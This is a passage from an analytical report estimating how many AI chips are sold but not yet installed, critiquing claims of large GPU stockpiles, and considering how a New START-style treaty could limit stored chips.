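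A company with 120 GB300 racks, each needing 0.2 megawatts including cooling, needs 24 megawatts. If its only hall has 20 megawatts, it can't power 20 of the racks. Worldwide, however, the number of racks, the power each one needs and the power available are all estimates, and the gap between the power needed and the power available is fairly small compared with either total.

### How much power the chips sold would need

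Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold from 2022 through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips sold of each model by that model's rated maximum power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The chips alone therefore account for about 12 gigawatts.

The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including those still in buyers' warehouses. Most of the numbers come from financial data because suppliers rarely publish unit sales. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data, Epoch divides Nvidia's AI computing revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

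Through October 2025, Epoch AI's model estimates 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% below the three million Nvidia reported shipping. For the older H100 and H200, it estimates 4.3 million, slightly above Nvidia's figure of four million. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting both would add only about 0.4 gigawatts of chip power.

Amazon's chips were harder to count. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. At 500 watts per chip, the cut removes 0.55 gigawatts. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, which predates the cut, totals 10.9 gigawatts through September 2025, with sales running at about 2 gigawatts a quarter. Another quarter at that rate would bring the total to about 13 gigawatts by the end of the year, or a little over 12 after the Trainium2 cut. The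 figure of 12 gigawatts therefore looks about right, or slightly low.

Epoch AI updated its sales data in November 2026 but has not published a newer total in gigawatts, so the total given here is a projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, including about 4 million in the final quarter of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, suppliers sold another 26 million H100-equivalents from January through November 2026. A mix of two-thirds GB300s and one-third Google TPUs needs about 500 watts per H100-equivalent, so the new chips add 13 gigawatts. All the chips sold through November 2026 would therefore need about 25 gigawatts for the chips alone, twice the figure at the end of 2025.

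### The overhead factor

Replacing the factor of 2.5 with the factor of about two that Epoch AI uses elsewhere would lower the 30-gigawatt figure to 24.

Epoch AI's detailed models suggest that no single factor is right. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the server power per GPU for several Nvidia systems. The *Methodology* for its data center database adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses at peak. The table combines these figures.

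| GPU | Rated power | With server and other computing equipment | With the whole site | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 watts | 1,450 watts | 1,740–2,030 watts | 2.5–2.9 |
| GB200 | 1,200 watts | 2,090 watts | 2,510–2,930 watts | 2.1–2.4 |
| GB300 | 1,400 watts | 2,220 watts | 2,660–3,100 watts | 1.9–2.2 |

The factor falls with each generation because the GPU uses a larger share of the server's power. A factor of 2.5 fits a stock of mostly H100s fairly well, even though Epoch AI derived it from a GB200 data center. By late 2026, GB300s made up much of the stock, so a factor between 2.0 and 2.5 seems best.

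Multiplying chips' rated power by 1.5 gives too low a figure to compare with a site's capacity, because a GB300 needs nearly 1.6 times its rated power before any cooling. The result is close to what chips use on average, since Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity. Anyone who compares average electricity use with maximum capacity is in effect using a factor of about 1.5, and will undercount the chips without power.

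### How much AI capacity is running

Epoch AI also has the best public count of running AI capacity. In late November 2026, its database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The five largest were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis; an Amazon campus for Anthropic in Indiana; the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas; Meta's Prometheus; and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

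For most sites, Epoch AI works from satellite images. It counts the cooling units outside a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts that to computing power. It checks the result against permits and company statements where it can. Epoch AI thinks an individual estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Many of those errors should cancel across 99 sites, unless the cooling model consistently overestimates or underestimates.

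The sites missing from the database are a bigger problem. It mostly covers the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites under 100 megawatts. The cooling model can't measure Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Many of the buildings that house chips sold in 2022 and 2023 are missing from the site total, even though the sales total includes those chips.

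Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's running AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its September estimate, reported in *AI data centers*, was 44% for 86 sites. Dividing the database's 20.4 gigawatts by 46% gives a world total of 44 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68 gigawatts across the confidence interval.

Epoch AI gets the 46% from its chip sales data, so using it to estimate running capacity and then subtracting that capacity from chip sales is circular. The 99 sites' 15.7 gigawatts of computing power would support about 9 gigawatts of chips at the GB200's ratio. If those are 46% of all running chips, the world is running just under 20 gigawatts of chips, about as many as suppliers had sold by the end of August. The apparently missing 5 gigawatts are about equal to the last three months of sales. Elsewhere in its work, Epoch AI assumes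 a one-quarter delay between sale and use, and it probably assumed something similar when it calculated the 46%.

SemiAnalysis's site-by-site tracking could supply a more independent total, but the article by Knuhtsen and colleagues doesn't give one for running AI capacity.

### The gap under different assumptions

The next table subtracts running capacity from the power that 25 gigawatts of chips would need in late November 2026. All figures are in gigawatts for the whole site, and a negative number means there is more power than the chips need.

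| Running AI capacity | Factor 1.5 (chips need 37.5) | Factor 2.0 (chips need 50) | Factor 2.5 (chips need 62.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the 99 sites and nothing else) | 17 | 30 | 42 |
| 26 (the sites are 79% of the total) | 12 | 24 | 37 |
| 44 (the sites are 46%) | −7 | 6 | 18 |
| 68 (the sites are 30%) | −31 | −18 | −6 |

With the middle estimate of running capacity, the result ranges from a surplus of 7 gigawatts to a shortage of 18. At a factor of 2.0, the gap is 6 gigawatts, equal to about two million GB300 GPUs costing $85 billion to $115 billion. At the assumed growth rate, suppliers would sell that much hardware in about seven weeks, so ordinary assembly, shipping and installation could account for the entire gap.

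The gap at a factor of 2.0 also disappears if the 99 sites hold 41% of the world's running capacity instead of 46%. This is quite possible even if Epoch AI's 46% is correct, because that figure is a share of computing power. The sites' share of electricity should be smaller, since they are newer than average and their chips do more computing per watt. At a factor of 2.5, the gap disappears at a share of 33%, which is still within Epoch AI's interval.

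Retirements of old chips probably don't explain the whole 6-gigawatt gap. All the chips sold before 2024 total only 1.4 gigawatts in Epoch AI's table. At a factor of 2.0, removing them all lowers the power needed by about 3 gigawatts, half of the gap. To close the rest, owners would also need to have retired over a third of the chips sold in 2024, which seems unlikely because even A100s were still renting at good prices in October 2026.

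A delay between sale and delivery matters more, since many GPUs go to a server maker first. If chips reach a cloud company two months after that first sale, those sold in October and November had not yet arrived. Excluding them removes more than 3 gigawatts of chips, or nearly 7 gigawatts at a factor of 2.0, and turns the 6-gigawatt gap into a small surplus. At a factor of 2.5, a three-month delay would remove more than half of the 18-gigawatt gap.

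Epoch AI estimates the full delay between sale and use at half a quarter to two quarters, but says detailed evidence is lacking. One of its few reference points is CoreWeave, which reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025 and had cut this to weeks by late that year. A one-quarter delay would mean that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point, and a two-quarter delay would mean about 12 million were. Each of these figures is the total sold by an earlier date, not a measurement of chips in use.

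An average delay can mislead too. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go straight into service. If the total sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all chips would be running. Assuming every chip waits a year would give only 40%, because it leaves out the recent chips that were installed at once.

The sign of the gap is therefore unreliable when the gap is less than about a quarter of the power the chips need, because using 2.5 instead of 2.0 alone raises that need by 25%. This comparison would be a good way to measure storage only with a much larger gap or an independent count of most of the world's running sites. Even then, the gap would include chips in server factories and in transit, which are not in storage.

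### Zitron's case that most GPUs are uninstalled

Ed Zitron claims that most of the GPUs in the AI buildout are in storage. If he is right, far more chips have been sold than the available power can run. In September 2026 he also wrote that Nvidia's growth came almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that "take years to install its GPUs". He does not calculate a worldwide total. He relies mainly on evidence about Microsoft and on a long search for finished data centers, which he published in May in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At.

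He is right that companies and reporters call a campus operational when only its first buildings are running, as they did with Amazon's Indiana campus when seven of 30 planned buildings were open. Microsoft also didn't answer when he asked whether the gigawatt it said it had added in a quarter was earning revenue. But his conclusion that large numbers of GPUs are uninstalled also depends on several weaker premises.

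One assumption is that Microsoft can represent the industry. Only about 2 of its 12 gigawatts of capacity were centered on AI chips, so a shortfall against the full 12 is weak evidence about chip storage even at Microsoft. It is even weaker evidence about Google, Amazon or Meta, which have their own chips, buildings and schedules. Of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, which together have 4.4 gigawatts of computing power, only one is Microsoft's.

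Zitron also assumes that capacity he could not find does not exist. He looked up Microsoft projects announced or started in recent years, including three in North Carolina and others in Quebec, Ohio, Wyoming and Wales, and found that almost none were finished. That is good evidence of slow construction, but Microsoft also leases buildings and rents chips from GPU clouds, as Zitron acknowledges, and it doesn't announce every site. Many of the projects he listed were also years from opening, too early for a sensible buyer to have ordered chips for them.

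Zitron also applied a strict test, counting data centers only once they were fully built and turned on. That test is suited to checking whether companies keep their promises, but GPUs can run in a campus's first finished building while others are still under construction. In May he counted two buildings at Abilene, of about 103 megawatts each. By late November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 824 megawatts of power for computing.

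Zitron's capacity estimates for the Fairwater sites are probably also too low. He added up the backup generators in air permits and got about 225 megawatts for Atlanta, assuming three of its buildings were complete. Epoch AI's November figure is 636 megawatts for computing equipment alone. Some of the difference must come from six months of construction, but Epoch AI also warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they use at peak. Zitron distrusts Epoch AI's estimates and says it overstated the capacity of Colossus 1, another Memphis site.

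The May article also contains an arithmetic error. Zitron converted Microsoft's claim of 4 gigawatts of new capacity into 2.96 gigawatts of computing equipment, and equated that with 284,600 H100s. That is 10.4 kilowatts per GPU, which is about what a server with eight H100s draws, so the capacity would hold about two million H100s. On his figures, Microsoft's new sites could not have held the 450,000 H100s it reportedly bought in 2024. With the right conversion, they could have held more than four times that number if all the sites were for AI.

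The best-documented cases contradict the claim that installation takes years. At Denton, CoreWeave installed more than 16,000 GPUs within two months of the building being ready.

Even without the circular 46%, Epoch AI's data make the broadest version of his claim, that most of the chips sold are uninstalled, hard to believe. If the 99 sites in its database are running 9 gigawatts of chips, they account for 36% of the 25 gigawatts sold. For most chips to be uninstalled, every other data center in the world combined could hold no more than 3.5 gigawatts. But suppliers had sold 5.4 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2024, many of them for buildings too old for the database, and Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of all AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, where the database has few sites. This argument would be weaker if many of the 99 sites had cooling in place but halls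 only half filled with chips.

The narrower claim that most chips sold in 2026 were not yet running by the end of November is harder to dismiss. Sales were growing so fast that the last four months or so probably accounted for half of the year's total. The claim would therefore be true if chips typically took a little over four months to go from first sale to first use. That is longer than Epoch AI's central estimate of one quarter but within its range. The delay would include server assembly and shipping, so only some of the chips not yet running would be in buyers' warehouses.

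### Evidence from construction and cloud spending

SemiAnalysis tracks the buildings that Zitron could not find, so its data is relevant to his claim. Its forecasts for the end of 2026 barely changed in six months, which suggests that most of the serious projects it follows were keeping to the dates it expected. Buyers who ordered chips for those dates would have had somewhere to put them, but those who relied on a developer's more optimistic schedule might not have. SemiAnalysis's list of late sites shows that this happened.

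Cloud spending provides another check, because customers generally pay for chips that are running. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, though both have wide error ranges. If much of the stated capacity had been in unfinished buildings, the bill should have been far smaller.

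Spending on computing has risen quickly since. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Higher prices account for some of the increase, since hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May, but most of it must pay for more computing, which cloud companies can supply only by installing chips.

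However, cloud revenue can't show how many chips are left over, because stored chips earn nothing. Azure's 43% growth can't be compared with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales either, because Azure also sells a lot of ordinary computing.

Epoch AI argues that Nvidia's continued strong sales suggest there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past, because buyers who were unable to install their chips for a long time would eventually order fewer. This is a good argument against a buildup of uninstalled chips that has lasted years, but a weaker one against a buildup that began six months ago, because buyers may keep ordering for a time to protect their place in the queue, as Amazon did when it began taking racks early.

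### Morgan Stanley's forecast of a power shortfall

Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley expects US data center developers to lack about a third of the electricity they would need through 2028 to run the chips the bank expects to be sold in that time. He doesn't give the underlying figures in gigawatts.

Suppliers have not yet made most of the chips in that calculation, and buyers can still order fewer, send them to other countries, build their own power plants or remove older chips to make room. Bryant concludes that investors' expectations for chip sales may be too high, in which case suppliers would sell fewer chips than expected rather than buyers storing more of them.

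Storing the whole shortfall would also be very expensive. In the illustration, 30 gigawatts of GB300s would be 150,000 racks, worth $450 billion to $600 billion and losing value every month. Buyers would probably cut their orders long before they had that many in storage.

Morgan Stanley's analysts also wrote that there are already "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". That fits what Amazon's emails show and suggests that storage was growing in the autumn of 2026. But the one-third figure is a share of the power needed over several years, so applying it to the chips already sold would give a number that Morgan Stanley never estimated.

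## How large a stored stock is normal, and what makes it swing

Even if every data center opened on time, some chips would be in storage, because racks can't be put into service the day they arrive. When deliveries are steady, the number in storage is monthly deliveries times the average wait in months, as in the earlier estimate for Amazon's racks. A company that receives 60,000 GPUs a month and starts each one after two months has about 120,000 waiting at any time. To compare companies of different sizes, we can use the stored share, which is stored chips divided by all the chips the owner holds. In this example, it would be about 40% for a company with 300,000 GPUs and 4% for one with three million.

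### The stored share of a growing fleet

If the total number of chips a company has received doubles every D months, and every chip waits w months before its first use, the chips running today are those that had arrived by w months ago. They make up 2^(−w/D) of all the chips received, so the stored share is 1 − 2^(−w/D). With a doubling time of 10 months and a wait of 3 months, about 81% of the chips are running and 19% are in storage.

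This share is large for a fairly short wait because recent arrivals make up so much of a fast-growing fleet. Faster growth raises the share even if no site is late. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. With the same three-month wait, an owner whose fleet tripled every year would have 24% of it in storage.

A fleet of constant size has a much lower share in storage, because new chips only replace old ones. If each chip lasts five years from delivery, a sixtieth of the fleet arrives every month, and a three-month wait puts 5% in storage. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years. A three-year life would raise the share to 8%, and a six-year life would lower it to 4%. If a company stopped growing, its stored share could therefore fall from 19% to 5% over a few years, even if it opened data centers no faster.

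For the same average wait, the share of chips in storage is lower when some chips wait longer than others, but only slightly if the waits are short. If half the chips are installed immediately and the other half wait six months, the share is 17%, compared with 19% if every chip waits three months.

### Chip numbers and computing power grow at different rates

The ten-month doubling time is only an illustration. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 9.2 million AI chips sold by September 2024 and 19.3 million a year later, a doubling time of about 11 months. At that rate, the formula gives a stored share of 17% for a three-month wait.

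That is a little too high because the formula assumes that quarterly sales grow as fast as the running total. The total doubled, mostly because it started from a low base, but suppliers' quarterly sales rose only 20%, from 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.70 million in the same quarter of 2025. Dividing the last three months of sales by the total is safer and gives 14%. Epoch AI's later cut to its Trainium2 estimate would lower this to about 13%.

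The computing power sold per quarter rose 2.9-fold over the same year, much faster than the number of chips, because the average chip sold went from 0.6 H100-equivalents to 1.4. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows that the largest machines have also grown both by adding chips and by using better ones. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled.

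The widely quoted doubling time of nine months is for computing power sold per quarter. With that figure, the formula gives a stored share of 21% of computing power for a three-month wait, 1.5 times the share by chip count. The share of computing power is higher because stored chips are newer than average and so more powerful.

| Wait | Doubling every 10 months (illustration) | Chip numbers, sales to September 2025 | Computing power, doubling every 9 months | Constant fleet, five-year life |
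|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 months | 19% | 14% | 21% | 5% |
| 6 months | 34% | 27% | 37% | 10% |
| 12 months | 56% | 53% | 60% | 20% |

The chip numbers are a year old, but the 14% share has probably not changed much. The earlier projection was that suppliers would sell 26 million H100-equivalents from January through November 2026. If those chips averaged two H100-equivalents each, that is 13 million chips, on top of roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 4.6 million of the 33 million, or 14%, would have been sold in the last three months.

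### How long chips ordinarily wait

The best public evidence on ordinary waiting time comes from Amazon, whose managers say it buys servers "a few months" before a data center enters service (cited by Bryant). On the July 2026 earnings call, Amazon contrasted this with buildings, which it spends money on about two years before they open (summarized in RBN Energy, 2026).

The managers didn't define "buying". They probably meant delivery or payment. They can't have meant placing the order, because a chip takes six to twelve months to arrive. Some of the "few months" is spent installing and testing the servers, which technicians must finish before a data center enters service, so a rack's time in a warehouse could be quite short.

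In a 2026 letter published by Amazon, Jassy gave a wider range: the company spends money 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. The 24 months presumably applies to land and buildings, and the 6 months to servers and chips. Chips ordinarily wait less than six months to be installed, though, because billing starts after a chip's first use and Amazon probably pays for some Trainium parts well before it has a finished chip.

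CoreWeave cut its wait from about three months to weeks during 2025, which also suggests that a short wait is normal. For a buyer whose sites are on schedule, a reasonable range is one to three months, including installation. At recent growth rates, 5% to 14% of chips, or 7% to 21% of computing power, would then count as stored even in a year with no unusual delays.

A longer wait also delays when servers earn back their cost. Amazon says this takes under three years, according to RBN Energy, so six months in a warehouse would add at least a sixth to that time.

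### What happens when a large site opens late

Uneven deliveries can make the stock swing even when every data center is on time. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65%, from roughly 485,000 a quarter to 800,000. If TPUs wait one month on average to be installed, the number waiting would have risen from about 160,000 to 270,000 in three months.

A late site changes the wait itself, and the number of chips affected can be very large. The calculation for a site of one gigawatt starts with the 1,400 watts that each GPU in a GB300 rack can draw. If nothing else used power, the site could run 714,000 of them. Overheads lower the number:

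| What the gigawatt covers | Overhead factor | Watts per GPU | GPUs at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment only | 1.6 | 2,240 | 446,000 |
| Whole site, typical overhead | 2.0 | 2,800 | 357,000 |
| Whole site, high overhead | 2.4 | 3,360 | 298,000 |

The middle row uses the factor of two from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A one-gigawatt site that opens late can therefore leave roughly 300,000 to 450,000 current GPUs with nowhere to be installed. In the middle case, they fill nearly 5,000 racks, together worth $15 billion to $20 billion.

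Suppose the buyer of 360,000 GPUs receives 60,000 a month from January through June and plans to start each batch a month after it arrives. The utility then delivers power six months late, and the buyer can't postpone the rack deliveries. The table shows how many GPUs are waiting at the end of each month.

| End of month | Site on time | Six months late | Six months late, then double-speed installation |
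|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| March | 60,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| June | 60,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| July | 0 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| August | 0 | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| October | 0 | 180,000 | 0 |
| December | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Following January | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stock takes about as long to drain as it took to fill, unless the buyer can speed up installation, which may be difficult. Installing 60,000 GPUs a month means 2,000 a day, and CoreWeave's messages about Denton mention a single day at slightly above that rate. Sustaining twice the rate for three months would take a much larger crew. A site that got power in July could therefore still have a full warehouse in the autumn simply because installers were working through the backlog.

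The peak also depends on how concentrated the deliveries are. If the same 360,000 GPUs arrived over twelve months, at 30,000 a month, each would wait seven months instead of one and the stock would level off at 210,000. The stock reaches the full 360,000 when the buyer learns of the delay too late to move the order and most of the racks arrive in a short period.

### One company and a whole country

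The 360,000 GPUs in this example have the computing power of about 900,000 H100s. If a GPU cloud had the same amount of computing power in service elsewhere, a delay at this one site would leave half its total in storage.

The late site would raise a hyperscaler's stored share less. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they still held that share in November 2026, when the world total was projected to be 46 million H100-equivalents, they would have an average of 6.5 million each, and the late site would add 14 percentage points to its owner's stored share. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States. At that share of the projected total, the country would have about 33 million H100-equivalents, and the late site would add less than 3 percentage points to the national stored share.

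Delays also average out across many sites. Suppose each new site has a 25% chance of opening six months late, close to the 26% that Sightline found for 2025, and the delays are unrelated. A company opening four sites in a year has a 32% chance that none is late and a 26% chance that two or more are, so its stored stock could easily be normal one year and several times larger the next. A country opening 40 sites should expect ten to be late, with about an 80% chance that the number is between seven and thirteen.

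But delays often share a cause. Governor Abbott's order in August 2026 paused new connections across most of Texas at once, and a shortage of transformers affects builders everywhere. Forty sites affected by the same problem could be late together, so the national total would swing about as much as a single company's.

The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the computing power sold each quarter has doubled every nine. If both trends continued, the largest site would account for a growing share of the total, and a delay there would have a larger effect on the national stock of uninstalled chips.

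### Changes of chip generation

A new generation of chips can affect every buyer in the same few months. Nvidia moved quickly from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 681,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 329,000 in the first quarter of 2025, while sales of the Blackwell B200 rose from 201,000 to 521,000. By the third quarter of 2025, the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, was outselling the B200 by more than 50%.

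Because Blackwell racks need liquid cooling, they could be waiting for suitable halls while halls built for H100s still had space.

Early faults add to the wait, and whose stock grows depends on where the fault occurs. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell's new packaging method at first produced too many defective units, and TSMC and Nvidia fixed this with a design change by late 2024. Packaging failures destroy chips before anyone can store them, so they reduce deliveries and tend to shrink buyers' stocks.

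The overheating and leaks in the first GB200 racks had the opposite effect, because the GPUs were already finished. Most B200s go into GB200 racks, so the 201,000 B200s sold in the last quarter of 2024 are a rough upper limit on how many could have been stuck at assemblers at the end of the year. Chips in racks that assemblers were still repairing were part of suppliers' stocks. If a buyer found the same fault after delivery, the chips would have counted as the buyer's stored stock until technicians got the racks running.

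Generation changes can leave suppliers with unsold older models too. Demand for AMD's MI325X was weaker than expected, and AMD's inventory of finished goods rose from about $1.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $2.5 billion in March 2026. The $2.5 billion includes ordinary processors, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that AI chips made up 40% of it, or about $1 billion at production cost. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of those chips were MI325Xs and the rest were newer models.

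The next changeover had begun by late 2026. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin generation but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and Epoch AI suggests that a lull between generations may explain some signs of slower growth. A lull tends to reduce buyers' stored stock, because sites keep opening while fewer racks arrive. The stock can then rise quickly when the new model arrives in large numbers.

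The stock can swing widely even when the buyer isn't stockpiling on purpose. A buyer who receives 60,000 GPUs a month and starts them after two months has 120,000 in storage. If deliveries halve for two months before the new model arrives, the stock falls to 60,000. If the new model then arrives at 90,000 a month and cooling work extends the wait to four months, the stock grows to 360,000, six times the low point.

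### Export rules

Export rules can suddenly leave finished chips without a legal buyer. Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker version of the H100, to comply with American limits on sales to China. Nvidia sold it from February 2024 until April 2025, when the US government extended its controls to cover it. Quarterly sales fell from about 362,000 chips in early 2025 to 17,000 in the third quarter.

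Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divides this by the cost of making an H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. This stock equals nearly two quarters of sales. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished most of these chips from February through April, so the stock probably built up over a few months rather than being a reserve held for years.

The choice of unit matters a lot in this case. The 650,000 H20s outnumbered the GPUs in the one-gigawatt example, but each has only 0.15 times the peak speed of an H100. Together they amount to under 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of that site's computing power.

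A rule change can also release a stock. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, another chip for China, in the second quarter of 2025. It reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, after the government granted licenses and AMD sold the chips. Almost half of the written-down stock by value was sold within about six months, and the sales did not depend on new data centers in the United States.

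The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 were a more powerful stock, equal to about 3.5% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost of $3,480 each, they made up more than a quarter of the value of Nvidia's finished goods. Epoch AI's estimate of when Nvidia made them, which it describes as very uncertain, suggests they had been in stock for an average of five and a half months.

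In all three cases the supplier owned the chips, so a count of buyers' stored chips would include none of them. Chinese buyers had their own reason to stockpile, because each tightening of US export rules, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, made later purchases less certain. If a company that needs 20,000 chips a month buys a year's supply just before a ban, it holds 240,000 when the ban starts and uses them up over the following year. The chips wait an average of six months.

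It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies stored this way. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H800, an earlier chip for China, rose 76% between the second and third quarters of 2023, just before the October ban. H100 sales rose 72% over the same period as Nvidia increased production, so the H800 increase may not reflect a rush to buy. The estimates are also poorly suited to detecting a rush, because Epoch AI calculates sales of China's versions largely from their assumed share of Nvidia's revenue, which would smooth out a sudden increase.

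Chips bought early aren't necessarily stored. A company with a powered hall gains nothing by leaving its chips in crates, and by early 2025 China reportedly had a great deal of unused data center space. Some chips bought as a precaution may therefore have been installed but left idle, rather than stored.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total even harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. A three-month wait would put at most about 400,000 of those in storage, about a third of the 1.3 million gap between the low and high smuggling estimates.

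## How a limit on stored chips would fit these stocks

A limit on stored chips would have to allow for ordinary waits of one to three months and for some sites running late, while preventing a country from building a large reserve. The closest precedent is the New START nuclear treaty, which covered weapons out of service as well as those ready to fire.

### What New START limited

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set three limits for each side:

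- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. The negotiators added the limit of 800 during the talks, according to the US Department of Defense. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, says the limit was meant to make it harder to "break out" of the treaty. Breaking out means leaving or violating a treaty and quickly putting reserve weapons into service.

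A side that deployed all 700 could keep another 100 launchers and bombers out of service, or 12.5% of its 800. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhauls at any time, and with 24 launch tubes each, they would fill up to 48 of those 100 places. The 800 also included test launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. American officials therefore had a good idea of how many launchers would normally be out of service and could check that the limit left room for them. Nobody has published comparable records for stored chips.

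New START did not limit the number of spare missiles. When a submarine went into overhaul, the crew removed its missiles. Those missiles then stopped counting toward the limit of 700, but the empty tubes still counted toward the limit of 800. Each side could keep spare missiles only at certain kinds of facilities and had to complete any move between them within 30 days.

A stored chip can't do anything without a powered hall, so it is more like a spare missile than an empty launcher. A treaty that copied New START closely would limit powered halls and track stored chips without limiting them. This would be a problem because, unlike missile silos, which have no civilian use, many powered halls do ordinary computing, including most of Microsoft's.

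New START also never forced a side to deploy anything. A country could have 500 launchers and bombers in service and 300 out of service, as long as the total stayed within 800. But an owner that exceeded a ceiling on stored chips could comply by installing the extra ones. That would increase the computing power in use, which the drafters of a chip treaty presumably would not want. They could avoid this by also limiting installed chips, or by letting owners put extra chips under inspectors' seals.

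New START entered into force in February 2011 and gave both sides seven years to meet its limits. It was due to last ten years, and in February 2021 the parties extended it for five more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. It expired in February 2026.

### Where the comparison with launchers fails

The number of launchers changed slowly, so a fixed limit could last for years. If the number of AI chips kept doubling about every 11 months, as it has recently, it would grow about 200-fold in the seven years that New START allowed for reductions.

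Chips also change owners, whereas New START barred the parties from transferring the weapons it covered to other countries. Amazon's planned sale and leaseback would change who owns the chips without moving any racks. Microsoft uses chips that GPU clouds own, and a treaty would have to specify whose allowance those chips count against.

Under New START, a missile began to count when it first left its production facility. A chip might leave a packaging plant in Taiwan, go into a rack in a second country and wait for a data center in a third. If chips counted from the time they left the packaging plant, the limit would have to be higher to allow for the months of assembly and shipping. Counting them only once the buyer received them would let the buyer reduce its total by leaving finished racks with the assembler.

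New START's rule for counting deployed launchers would transfer well to chips. Under the earlier START treaty, most launchers counted as deployed whether or not they held a missile, and two missiles stored next to each other could be in different categories. New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile. It also gave each missile a unique identifier and required a notice whenever one went into or came out of a launcher. Chips would need many more notices. Amazon installs about 6,200 chips a day, so even one notice for every 72 chips would mean about 86 notices a day from one company.

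### What published proposals say about stored chips

None of the proposals discussed here appears to set a numerical limit on stored chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations and two include caps on chip production, but no category is a limit on stored chips.

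The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and put most AI chips under monitoring.

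Any group of AI chips in one place with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. The definition makes no exception for chips without power. A single GB300 rack is 11 times the threshold, so a warehouse holding one would have to be declared. Countries would have 120 days to register their chips and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Surplus and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

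Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory until its installation in a declared facility. This tracking would cover a chip's entire time in storage but would not limit how many chips could be stored or for how long. The provision closest to a storage limit is a power to cap annual chip production, partly to prevent "stockpiling that would reduce the time required" for a country to develop superintelligence after withdrawing.

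The draft requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, so a ceiling on all unpowered chips would penalize owners for complying. The ceiling should therefore cover only chips outside data centers. The draft's 90-day register is also too infrequent to measure ordinary storage, because a rack that waits one month can arrive and leave between updates.

Other proposals say less about storage:

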